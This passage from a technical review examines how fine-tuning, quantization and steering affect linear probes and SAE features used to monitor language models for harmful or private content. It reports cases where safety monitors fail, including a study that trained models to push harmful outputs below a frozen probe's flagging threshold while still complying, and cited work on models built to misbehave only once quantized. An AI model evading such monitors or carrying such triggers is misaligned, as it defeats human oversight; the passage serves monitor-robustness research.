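The effect of a rotation on a probe depends on how much the activations vary along other directions. Suppose the positive and negative examples are 1 unit apart along the probe's direction w, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Suppose also that the activations have a standard deviation of 5 along a perpendicular direction unrelated to the property. If fine-tuning rotates the representation by 10° in the plane of these two directions, the old probe keeps 98% of the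 distance between the groups. But it also picks up irrelevant variation with a standard deviation of 5 × sin 10°, or 0.87, and the AUC falls to 0.76. A new probe would recover the original AUC.

This may be what happens to the privacy probe. Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, could lie in a direction along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning would displace it more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. This remains a hypothesis because Duan's experiments measure where probes fail but don't identify which directions move.

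### Repairing a stale probe

If fine-tuning had erased the information, a new probe would do no better than the old one. Duan retrained probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cells and calculated how much of the lost AUC they regained:

recovery = (retrained AUC − frozen AUC) / (original AUC − frozen AUC)

The median was 0.981, so in a typical cell nearly all the information was still there and still linearly readable.

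Retraining requires labelled examples. Duan also tested a cheaper repair that needs none, which translates the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. An operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix M that maps each new activation h′ to the corresponding old one h. The original probe then computes

score = w·(Mh′) + b

As a toy example, suppose fine-tuning swaps two coordinates, so that a text whose activation was (3, 1) now has (1, 3). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gave this text a score of 3 before fine-tuning and gives it 1 afterward. Applying the matrix that swaps the coordinates back restores the score of 3. The operator can fit one such matrix per layer and use it for every probe at that layer.

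Duan tested realignment on 216 cells covering three fine-tuned versions. Of these, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. The privacy probe needed repair in 51 of its 54 cells. Its AUC had fallen by 0.13–0.15 from an original 0.855, and realignment brought it back to 0.853–0.861. The harmfulness probe returned to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951 originally. Random matrices and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

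Duan had prepared three more demanding repairs in case realignment failed: recalibrating the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and fully retraining the probe. Judged by AUC, none was needed in any cell. But recalibration usually rescales scores without changing their order, which leaves the AUC unchanged, so a test based on AUC can't show whether recalibration was needed.

### Predicting which probes will fail

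An operator with many probes may not want to re-test all of them after every update. Duan trained statistical models to predict the drop in AUC from information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the original probe's accuracy and the distance between the average positive and negative activations. Duan compared these models with lookup tables that predict the average drop for similar cases. The figures below are rank correlations between predicted and actual drops, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

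| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One type of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had set an improvement of 0.05 as the standard for success, and the predictor met it in every case except a new language model. In that test, the predictor could be trained on only one model because the benchmark includes just two. If an operator can re-test only 30% of the cells, choosing them with the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

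### Fine-tuning that leaves probes intact

A probe sometimes still works after its model is fine-tuned. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to the developers' instruction-tuned versions of those models.

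The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. On held-out types of prompt, the change in AUC ranged from −0.006 to +0.027. On a second prompt set, OR-Bench, AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.053. Results were similar for distilled versions of the same models.

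A probe could keep working on a modified model just by responding to keywords, which any version of the model will represent. Tsatsos checked this with a text-only classifier, which had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest. The probes on the base models scored between 0.88 and 0.93, so they detected more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the classifier was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.20.

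Instruction tuning did change the representation, rotating the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 17° to 34°. If the two groups formed round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation after a rotation by an angle θ, or 87% at 30°. The resulting drop in AUC is small when the groups start far apart. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC, so an operator can't judge a probe by the angle alone.

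Several differences could explain why Duan found more damage. Duan's worst results came from the privacy probe, while Tsatsos tested only probes for harmful requests. Duan's own harmfulness probe lost only 0.017 AUC under privacy training. Training breadth may also matter, since the shifts in narrowly fine-tuned models mostly disappeared when the training data included unrelated text. Neither study varies breadth alone, so its contribution is unknown.

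### A stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

Both of Duan's criteria use AUC, so they miss any change that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a probe with normally distributed scores has an AUC of 0.95, and its threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate and catches half of the positives. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. Lowering every score by the same amount reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, but also reduces the share of positives caught to 31%. The AUC stays at 0.95 in both cases. In a cascade like Anthropic's, which escalated 5.5% of traffic, a rise of just under 0.4 standard deviations would double the escalation rate, again assuming normally distributed scores.

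Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, demonstrated the problem with artificial data by comparing a shift common to both groups with a weakening of the signal that separates them.

| Change to the activations | AUC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Large common shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| Signal reduced to 60% | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
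| Signal reduced to 30% | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 |

Applying the same shift to every example left the AUC unchanged but reduced accuracy almost to chance. Setting a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Because these changes were artificial, the results show that AUC can miss a loss of accuracy, but not how often real quantization causes one.

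Varshney recommends a check that can distinguish the two cases. The operator runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits a line to the scores:

new score ≈ a + c × old score

If the scores have only shifted, the slope c is 1 and the intercept a is nonzero, and a new threshold is enough to correct the probe. A slope below 1 indicates a weaker signal. In the artificial data, the slope was 0.69 when the signal fell to 60% and 0.45 when it fell to 30%. The fit needs no labels, so it is easy to run on a quantized model before deployment.

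Shifts common to both classes do occur in real models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, fine-tuned models to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones were below the threshold for flagging. The models still complied with many harmful requests. A new probe on the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before the training, so the activations still separated harmful from harmless answers. This is an extreme case, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target the probe.

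In Tsatsos's tests, the original probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, although the AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction.

Duan did record two measures that are closer to an operator's needs: recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities a probe assigns and how often it is right. In the prediction experiment, both describe the probe before the update. Adding them and the original AUC to a basic description of each cell raised the rank correlation only from 0.669 to 0.678. Knowing a probe's calibration before an update therefore helps little in predicting its loss of AUC, and it doesn't show whether the old threshold will still be right afterwards.

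### How far the quantization result reaches

The 840 quantization cells come from only seven quantized models, five versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two of the other model. Cells from the same quantized model share its rounding errors, so they are far from independent, and the absence of failures is weaker evidence than it would be in 840 independent tests. GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8, which are common in production, were each tested on only one 7-billion-parameter model.

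Tsatsos's largest models, at 32 billion parameters, were loaded in NF4 to fit into memory. The probe trained on the quantized base model had the highest XSTest AUC of the four, at 0.931. This is limited evidence because the base model and its successors were all in NF4. It shows that a probe can work when trained on activations from a 4-bit model, but doesn't test whether a probe trained on a full-precision model still works after that model is quantized.

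Duan recommends spot checks after quantization and a full re-test after any fine-tuning. The spot checks matter most for fragile probes and crude formats. For example, in *ProbeX*, an open-source project that builds on Duan's study, plain rounding to 4 bits lowered a privacy probe's AUC by 0.23 at one layer.

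## Cases in which quantization damages what a monitor reads

None of Duan's 840 quantization cells counted as a failure, but most of the formats in that benchmark limit rounding error. Experiments with cruder rounding, fewer bits or weaker signals have found damage.

### A privacy probe that plain rounding breaks

*ProbeX* runs a frozen linear probe inside live vLLM and SGLang servers and reads the residual stream as the model generates text. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The activations taken from the servers had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with those from ordinary research code, and a refusal probe reached an AUC of 0.994 on XSTest in both engines. The losses below are therefore unlikely to come from faulty extraction.

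The privacy probe lost 0.23 AUC at layer 20, but only under plain round-to-nearest INT4. FP8, an FP8 key-value cache, 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ did not damage the probes. AWQ and GPTQ also store weights in 4 bits, so the difference probably comes from how they limit rounding error.

Plain rounding doesn't break every probe. A preregistered 2026 experiment applied it to Qwen3-4B at 8, 4 and 3 bits and tested three frozen probes on identical text. One predicted whether the model would use a tool to end the conversation, one detected expressed distress, and the third, a control, identified the task's topic.

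| AUC of the frozen probe | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Topic (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

At 3 bits, the first probe's accuracy at its old threshold fell by 15 percentage points, while its AUC fell by only 0.05. Most of the damage was therefore a shift shared across the scores, which a new threshold could correct. The 3-bit model was barely usable anyway, with a perplexity of 511 compared with 18 for the original.

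The same experiment found a change at 4 bits that the AUC doesn't show. When the original and the 4-bit model read the same text, the 4-bit model's activations lay 0.14 units further along a distress direction. When each model wrote its own replies, the difference grew to 0.53, because small changes in the activations had altered the text, which then altered later activations. Replaying stored conversations can therefore understate how far a monitor's readings will shift in production.

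### Checking a probe without new labels

ProbeX also offers a check for quantized models that needs no newly labelled data. The operator runs examples with known labels through the quantized model, computes the difference of means Δμ and compares it with the frozen probe's direction w:

retention = cos(w, Δμ in the quantized model) / cos(w, Δμ in the bf16 model)

The unquantized model uses the 16-bit format bf16. Retention is computed by dividing by the bf16 cosine because a trained probe rarely points exactly along the difference of means, even in its own model. Suppose the probe is w = (1, 0) and the difference of means in bf16 is Δμ = (1, 2), so their cosine is 0.45. If quantization changes Δμ to (0.9, 2.1), the cosine is 0.39 and the retention is 0.88. If it changes Δμ to (0.02, 2), the retention is 0.02.

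The check works because w·Δμ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, so at zero retention the frozen probe gives positive and negative examples the same average score. In ProbeX's tests, retention fell to about zero exactly where the probe broke, and the check separated broken from intact probes perfectly across 53 cells.

That perfect result is weak evidence, because the developers got the idea for the check from the same 53 cells. Also, all the failures came from one probe in one format. It is unknown whether the check would catch a different kind of failure.

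A retention check would miss some damage. If quantization adds the same vector to every activation, the difference in means, Δμ, doesn't change and retention stays at 1, but the probe's threshold is now wrong. An operator would also need to compare the probe's scores before and after quantization, for example with Varshney's line fit.

Sampling noise is another problem, since Δμ is only an estimate. Varshney gives a formula for how well two estimates of the same direction agree when they come from separate halves of the data:

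expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

In this formula, n is the number of examples per class, d is the width of the residual stream, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread in one dimension. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, d is 1,536 and ρ is about 61 at the layer with the clearest separation. With 89 examples per class, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982. If ρ were 10, as it might be for a subtler property, the expected cosine would be 0.59. A moderate drop in cosine can therefore be noise, but a drop to zero in a well-measured direction is hard to explain by noise.

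Varshney used this kind of baseline to test whether quantization moves the refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. At INT8, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999. At INT4 it was 0.965, lower than the average cosine of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005) between directions computed from two halves of the data in the INT4 model. Varshney concludes that 4-bit rounding rotated the direction. The angle is about 15°, so a probe along the old direction would keep 96% of the original separation.

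### Damage to sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many match a recognizable concept. The SAE for Gemma-2-2B in the experiment below has 16,384 features, while the model's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. A feature's value is typically w·h + b when that exceeds a cutoff and zero otherwise, so a feature resembles a linear probe that outputs zero on most tokens.

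Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied plain rounding to the weights of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, leaving the SAEs unchanged. Duan ran the same tokens through the original and rounded models (500,000 for Gemma and 200,000 for Pythia) and calculated the correlation between each feature's values before and after rounding. Among features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, those with a correlation above 0.9 were classed as surviving, those below 0.5 as damaged, and those in between as degraded.

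| Bits | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +371.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% |

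At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its features had degraded. An operator who chose a format by perplexity alone would have preferred this version to the original. Perplexity improved in all five random subsets of the text that Duan tried. In a second test, which gave the model more context, it also improved at 6 bits, where barely half the features survived.

The improvement of a few percent in perplexity may not carry over to normal use. The unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in the second, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 7.9 for Qwen3-4B on the same corpus. Different models aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Gemma was predicting the text unusually badly. This problem doesn't affect the evidence for the loss of features, which comes from correlations that don't depend on the perplexity calculation.

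Perplexity can miss the damage because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the next token, averaged over a text. Many features can change a little without altering that average much. In Duan's account, a feature survives if its own signal is large compared with the rounding error. If rounding adds independent noise with a standard deviation s times the feature's own, the correlation becomes

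correlation = 1 / √(1 + s²)

If quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a strong feature with a standard deviation of 1 keeps a correlation of 0.96 with its original values and survives, while the correlation for a weak feature with a standard deviation of 0.3 falls to 0.71. The data fit this account. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activation survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. A predictor that used only statistics from the original model identified the surviving features with an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma and 0.92 on Pythia. Once Duan accounted for strength, rare features were no more fragile than common ones.

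These results look much worse than the ones for probes, partly because the standard is stricter: a surviving feature has to reproduce its old value on nearly every token, while a probe only has to keep two groups apart. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to s = 0.48. If a probe had an AUC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores within each class, adding the same relative noise to those scores would lower the AUC only to 0.93. The stricter standard suits an operator who reads individual features, because a weak feature may no longer mean the same thing after rounding.

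Duan tested simulated plain rounding, not GPTQ or AWQ, and didn't test whether steering with a degraded feature still works. ProbeX's results suggest that better methods would do less damage at 4 bits, but nobody has measured that for these features.

### Which layers matter

Quantization does more harm in some layers than in others, and probes can help find the layers that are most easily damaged. A small 2026 experiment trained a linear probe on every layer of BERT-base, an older language model with 12 layers, to find where it represents parts of speech, names and phrase boundaries. It then quantized one layer at a time. The damage to each signal came from quantizing the layer where the probe read it best, or layers just before it.

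The experimenter next kept the important layers at 8 bits and reduced the rest to 2 bits, for an average of 5 bits. On three new datasets, this retained 99% to 100% of full-precision accuracy. Rounding every layer equally retained 16% to 41%, and protecting the layers that the map marked as unimportant retained 2% to 41%. Protecting randomly chosen layers also did badly in the original tests. The general pattern held in Qwen2.5-3B. Depending on the signal, 25 to 32 of its 36 layers came after the signal's peak and could be rounded heavily without harming the signal.

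Part of that result follows from the model's structure. For a fixed text, the activations at layer 12 don't depend on later layers, so rounding those layers can't affect a probe at layer 12. An operator could therefore protect a probe by keeping only the layers up to it at higher precision. That wouldn't protect the model's answers, which also depend on the later layers. The experiment covered narrow word-labelling tasks with one random seed, and its author doubts that the method would work for general knowledge.

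Protecting a probe is also pointless below some level of precision, because the model's own predictions change too much. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared the most likely next token in original and compressed models on the same text. With 2-bit weights, that token changed 94% to 100% of the time.

### Four-bit activations

AWQ and GPTQ normally round only the weights. Newer hardware supports 4-bit floating-point formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4, which operators can use for activations as well. The studies below measured errors or task performance in this setting, but none tested a frozen safety probe.

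The main danger is that outliers make small values round to zero. In INT4, this happens to anything below one fourteenth of the largest value. Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe how uneven a vector is by its crest factor, the largest value divided by the root-mean-square (RMS) value. The cutoff for deletion is then

cutoff = (crest factor / 14) × RMS

Measured crest factors (the peak value divided by the RMS value) in ordinary activations ranged from 7 to 47, which puts the cutoff below which values round to zero between half the RMS value and more than three times it. In the worst case, nearly everything except the outliers becomes zero. A rotation that spreads outliers over all the coordinates reduced the crest factor to between 3.5 and 3.9. If the rotated values are normally distributed, about a fifth of them still become zero. Without rotation, the models were unusable at 4 bits.

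Perplexity understated the damage even in rotated models. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other tested models knew as one that they all knew. Probes may also lose weak signals first, as Duan's SAEs did, but question answering is only indirect evidence for that.

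Rotation can create a separate problem for probes that has nothing to do with rounding. Sathyanarayanan and Xu undo the rotation after quantizing, so the residual stream keeps its original coordinates. Some methods, including the widely used QuaRot, merge a rotation Q into the weights and leave the residual stream rotated. A frozen probe then points the wrong way, as it can after fine-tuning. But here the operator knows Q and doesn't have to estimate a realignment matrix. Rotating the probe too restores the original score exactly, because

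(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

An operator who forgot this step could mistake a change of coordinates for severe quantization damage.

The 4-bit floating-point formats limit the effect of outliers differently, by giving each small block of values its own scale. In *Diagnosing FP4 inference*, Cim (2026) quantized individual parts of three Qwen2.5 models to NVFP4 and MXFP4. The MLP up- and down-projections were the most sensitive, and the attention matrices were the least. Early layers could also be highly sensitive, especially in MXFP4, and an error in an early layer reaches every probe after it. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) identifies activation outliers as the main difficulty for 4-bit inference.

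Rounding the residual stream itself can give different prompts identical vectors, which no probe can tell apart, even after retraining. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally and then rounded its stored last-token vectors. Different prompts still had different vectors at 8 bits, but some had identical ones at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. An operator who saves activations for later analysis should therefore be wary of storing them in 4 bits with one scale per layer.

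### The key-value cache

Rounding the key-value cache also changes the residual stream, because each new token draws on the stored keys and values. ProbeX found no harm from an 8-bit cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters at lower precision and found that some lost much of their tendency to refuse. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all.

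*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a version of the paper with a different subtitle, reports how much of the 3-bit rounding error fell along the refusal direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error had an average length of 131.7, with a component of 7.50 (5.7%) along that direction. In Mistral-7B, the average length was 29.2 and the component was 0.91 (3.1%). Random error would have a component of about 1.6%, so the measured shares were two to four times what chance would predict. The component was larger in Qwen mostly because its total error was larger, since a few outlier channels stretched the rounding scale.

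The researchers took these measurements at a single early layer in each model and didn't run a probe. The measurements still show that the random-error argument can fail for a direction that safety monitors commonly use.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A small rounding error can therefore cause a large change if it alters which experts are picked. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) explains that this happens only when the error is larger than the gap between the router's scores for the last chosen expert and the first rejected one. If those scores are 1.02 and 1.00, a relative error of 0.01 is harmless, but one of 0.03 can swap the two experts.

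Such swaps are common. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the original Qwen3-30B-A3B with a 4-bit AWQ version. In each of the model's 48 layers, a router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. On average, 31% of tokens had a different top expert in the AWQ version, and 87% had at least one change among the eight. The router's weights weren't quantized, so the changes came entirely from errors in the activations it received.

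The effect on probes could be much smaller than these figures suggest, because swaps usually happen between experts with nearly equal scores and the other chosen experts still contribute to the output. But the usual argument for robustness assumes small, smooth errors, and a change of expert isn't one. ProbeX's three models don't use experts, so its AWQ results don't show how large the effect is. An operator of a quantized mixture-of-experts model should test its probes directly.

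### A working probe on a model that behaves differently

Quantization can make a model less safe even when a probe still reads it correctly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Seven of those nine were among the eleven combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ.

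The largest drops were in Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Mistral-7B lost 16 with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ. Yet in every AWQ and GPTQ model Kadadekar examined internally, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. Varshney's analysis shows why the direction could still have rotated slightly, but it clearly hadn't disappeared. Language models judged the refusals. A second judge agreed with the first on about 90% of a large sample, and its disagreements didn't change which combinations counted as dangerous.

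Missed detections do more harm when quantization weakens the model's refusals. Suppose a probe misses 20% of harmful requests and the original model refuses 90% of those, so 2% of harmful requests get an answer. If quantization lowers the refusal rate to 30%, then 14% of harmful requests get an answer, even though the probe is as accurate as before.

The change can also be deliberate. Kadadekar cites 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can make a model behave differently once it is quantized, so a model that passes a check at full precision may still fail it after quantization.

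## Steering vectors on 8-bit and 4-bit models

Quantization can interfere with steering by changing the activations from which a developer computes the vector, and by changing how the later layers respond when a hook adds the vector. A vector could therefore keep its direction but need a different strength, or have the intended effect but do more damage to the model's other abilities. Frozen probes mostly keep working in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but a probe only has to keep two groups of scores apart, whereas a steered model has to keep writing sensible text.

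Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested steering vectors on quantized models. Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector on each quantized model and tested whether steering reduced accuracy more than it did at full precision. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) applied vectors from the full-precision model to the quantized one, which Bhandari and Wade had left for later work.

### The cost of steering at equal effect

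Steering usually makes a model a little worse at unrelated tasks. Measuring that damage at the same strength α on two versions of a model can mislead, because if NF4 weakened the vector's effect, steering would look cheaper on the NF4 version only because it was doing less. Bhandari and Wade therefore compare versions at the same change in behavior. They steer each version at a range of strengths and find the strength α* at which the behavior has moved a set fraction of the way, usually half, to the most extreme value that the full-precision model reached. They then measure accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with and without steering:

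loss = accuracy at α = 0 − accuracy at α*

contrast = loss on the quantized model − loss at full precision

For example, suppose the full-precision model reaches the target at α = 4, and its accuracy falls from 86% to 82%. The NF4 version reaches the target at α = 4.4, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 81%. The losses are 0.04 and 0.03, so the contrast is −0.01, meaning that steering reduced accuracy slightly less in the NF4 version.

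Bhandari and Wade steered the sentiment of text written by Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed each vector as the difference in means between positive and negative examples, added it at one middle layer, and used a separate classifier to judge the sentiment of the output. They repeated the procedure five times per model with fresh examples. Each accuracy measurement used about 200 math problems. Brackets below show 90% intervals.

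| Model | INT8 contrast | NF4 contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two versions equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero. When they pool the three models, INT8 meets that standard but NF4 doesn't. They treat even the INT8 result as descriptive because they have only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behavior so far.

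The margin of 0.03 is wide, since steering caused a loss of only 0.02 to 0.05 in the full-precision models. An extra loss just inside the margin could more than double the smallest of those losses. The INT8 result is stronger than its label implies, because the upper end of the interval is an extra loss of only 0.007. For NF4 the upper end is 0.033, so the data don't rule out that steering causes about twice as much loss in a 4-bit model as in a full-precision one.

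Mistral also pulls the pooled NF4 figure down. Its contrast of −0.080 is weak evidence that steering does less damage after 4-bit quantization, because NF4 had already damaged the model. In a second set of runs, Mistral's accuracy without steering was 54.5% at full precision, 48.0% at INT8 and 36.5% at NF4. The 18-point drop at NF4 was far larger than the drop from steering. Qwen, Llama and Gemma-2-9B lost only 2 to 5 points at NF4. A model that solves about a third of the problems has fewer correct answers to lose, so its loss from steering tends to be smaller.

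The steering strength α needed for the same effect on the quantized models ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the full-precision value, with no consistent direction. An earlier pilot at a different layer had suggested that quantized models need 10% to 20% more, but this result didn't recur. A developer who keeps the full-precision α could therefore overshoot on one model and undershoot on another, and no general correction factor would help.

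The choice of accuracy test also matters. Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they score from a single forward pass. They add the vector only at the last position, so it is applied once for a multiple-choice answer but at every new token when the model writes out a solution. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they added the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. A steering setting could therefore pass a multiple-choice check after quantization and still ruin longer answers.

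### Steering length until the output collapses

Bhandari and Wade also tried to steer the length of the model's reasoning. They made a vector from pairs of long-winded and terse answers and applied it in both directions, this time on four models.

Steering toward longer answers had a gradual effect at first, with Qwen's median output rising from 203 to 258 tokens as α went from 0 to 40. At higher strengths the outputs grew much longer (the NF4 version of Qwen reached a median of 725 tokens at α = 60), and then the models stopped finishing their answers, running into the 2,048-token limit or repeating themselves. Steering toward shorter answers barely worked. The models cut 12% to 30% of their usual length, and at the next step in strength they returned empty answers.

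The vectors have length 1, so α is the length of the update the hook adds to the residual stream. The last column below is α divided by the average length of the stream at that layer.

| Model | Strengths with few or no failures | Greatest shortening before collapse | Usable strength relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | about 15% | up to 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | about 12% | up to 50% |
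| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | about 27% | up to 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | about 30% | up to 64% (shorter) or 85% (longer) |

The largest usable α differs by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma, but by a factor of less than six when measured relative to the size of the residual stream. Most of the difference in α therefore comes from the size of the stream, but the rest is large enough that a developer can't copy even a relative strength from one model to another.

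Varshney found a similar limit with a refusal vector on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A vector with the same norm as the residual stream made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts. At four times that norm, refusals fell to zero at every precision. Varshney didn't measure text quality, so the refusals may have disappeared because the model was producing nonsense.

In Bhandari and Wade's data, INT8 and NF4 left the shape of the curves and the approximate point of collapse unchanged. But each strength was tested on only about ten prompts, so one failed answer is a failure rate of about 10%, and Mistral's safe range ends about one tested step from the first failures. These measurements are too coarse to rule out that quantization moves the safe limit by a fraction of a step. An operator who runs close to the limit at full precision should find it again on the quantized model, and watch the share of failed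 answers instead of the average effect.

Collapse also invalidated the equal-effect comparison. The method chooses a steering strength that moves behavior halfway to its most extreme value. For length, that value was zero on three of the four models, recorded at strengths where every answer had failed, so the halfway point was on the edge of the collapse. Steering lowered accuracy by an average of 0.08 where few answers failed at strengths around the chosen point, and by an average of 0.53 where at least 30% failed.

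Bhandari and Wade then excluded every strength with more than 10% failures and recalculated the losses. At full precision, these were about 0.02 or less. Llama's loss at INT8 was 0.231, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.327, which is too large to conclude much about INT8. Accuracy had also been measured at the strengths selected with the faulty rule, which were often some distance from the corrected ones. It is therefore still unclear whether quantization increases the loss from length steering.

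### A cosine of 0.945, worked out

Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors on the quantized models and found that they pointed in almost the same direction as the full-precision ones. Cosine similarity was 0.989–0.998 at INT8 and 0.945–0.990 at NF4. Llama's vectors changed the most (0.945–0.962 at NF4) and Gemma's the least (0.988–0.990).

The lowest figure, 0.945, corresponds to an angle of 19°. If a developer applies the old vector to the quantized model, the push splits into a part along the new direction and a part across it:

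along = α × 0.945

across = α × √(1 − 0.945²) = α × 0.33

At α = 8, near the top of Llama's range for longer answers, the push has a component of 7.6 along the new direction and 2.6 perpendicular to it (7.6² + 2.6² ≈ 8²). Raising α by 6% would restore the full push along the new direction, but it would also increase the perpendicular component by 6%.

The missing 5.5% of useful push is minor, since the strength needed for a given effect varied by more than that. The sideways part is harder to judge because its effect depends on where it points. If it points in a random direction, it moves the activations along any other particular direction by only about 0.04, which should do no harm. If it lines up with a direction the model uses, a third of the push goes somewhere the developer didn't intend.

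This calculation treats the new vector as correct, which it may not be. Both vectors are estimates from a limited number of examples, and Bhandari and Wade suggest that quantization adds noise to the averages behind the new one. They drew five sets of examples per model but compared vectors only between precisions. Comparing vectors between sets at a single precision would show how much of the 19° is ordinary sampling error. Steering the quantized model with each vector in turn and comparing the outputs can settle whether the new vector is correct.

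### Moving a vector to the quantized model

Makarov did this for toxicity on two small base models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. The vectors were computed from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic internet comments and pushed activations toward the non-toxic side. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, for up to 50 tokens each, and the toxic-bert classifier scored the continuations.

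Makarov compared difference-of-means steering, which adds the same vector to every token's activation, with a clustered map, which varies the vector by token. To build the map, a developer clusters the toxic and non-toxic activations separately, then pairs each toxic cluster with one or more nearby non-toxic clusters. Each toxic cluster gets its own displacement, which runs from its center to the centers of its paired clusters. During generation, the map shifts each token's activation by a mixture of these displacements, giving the most weight to the clusters closest to that activation.

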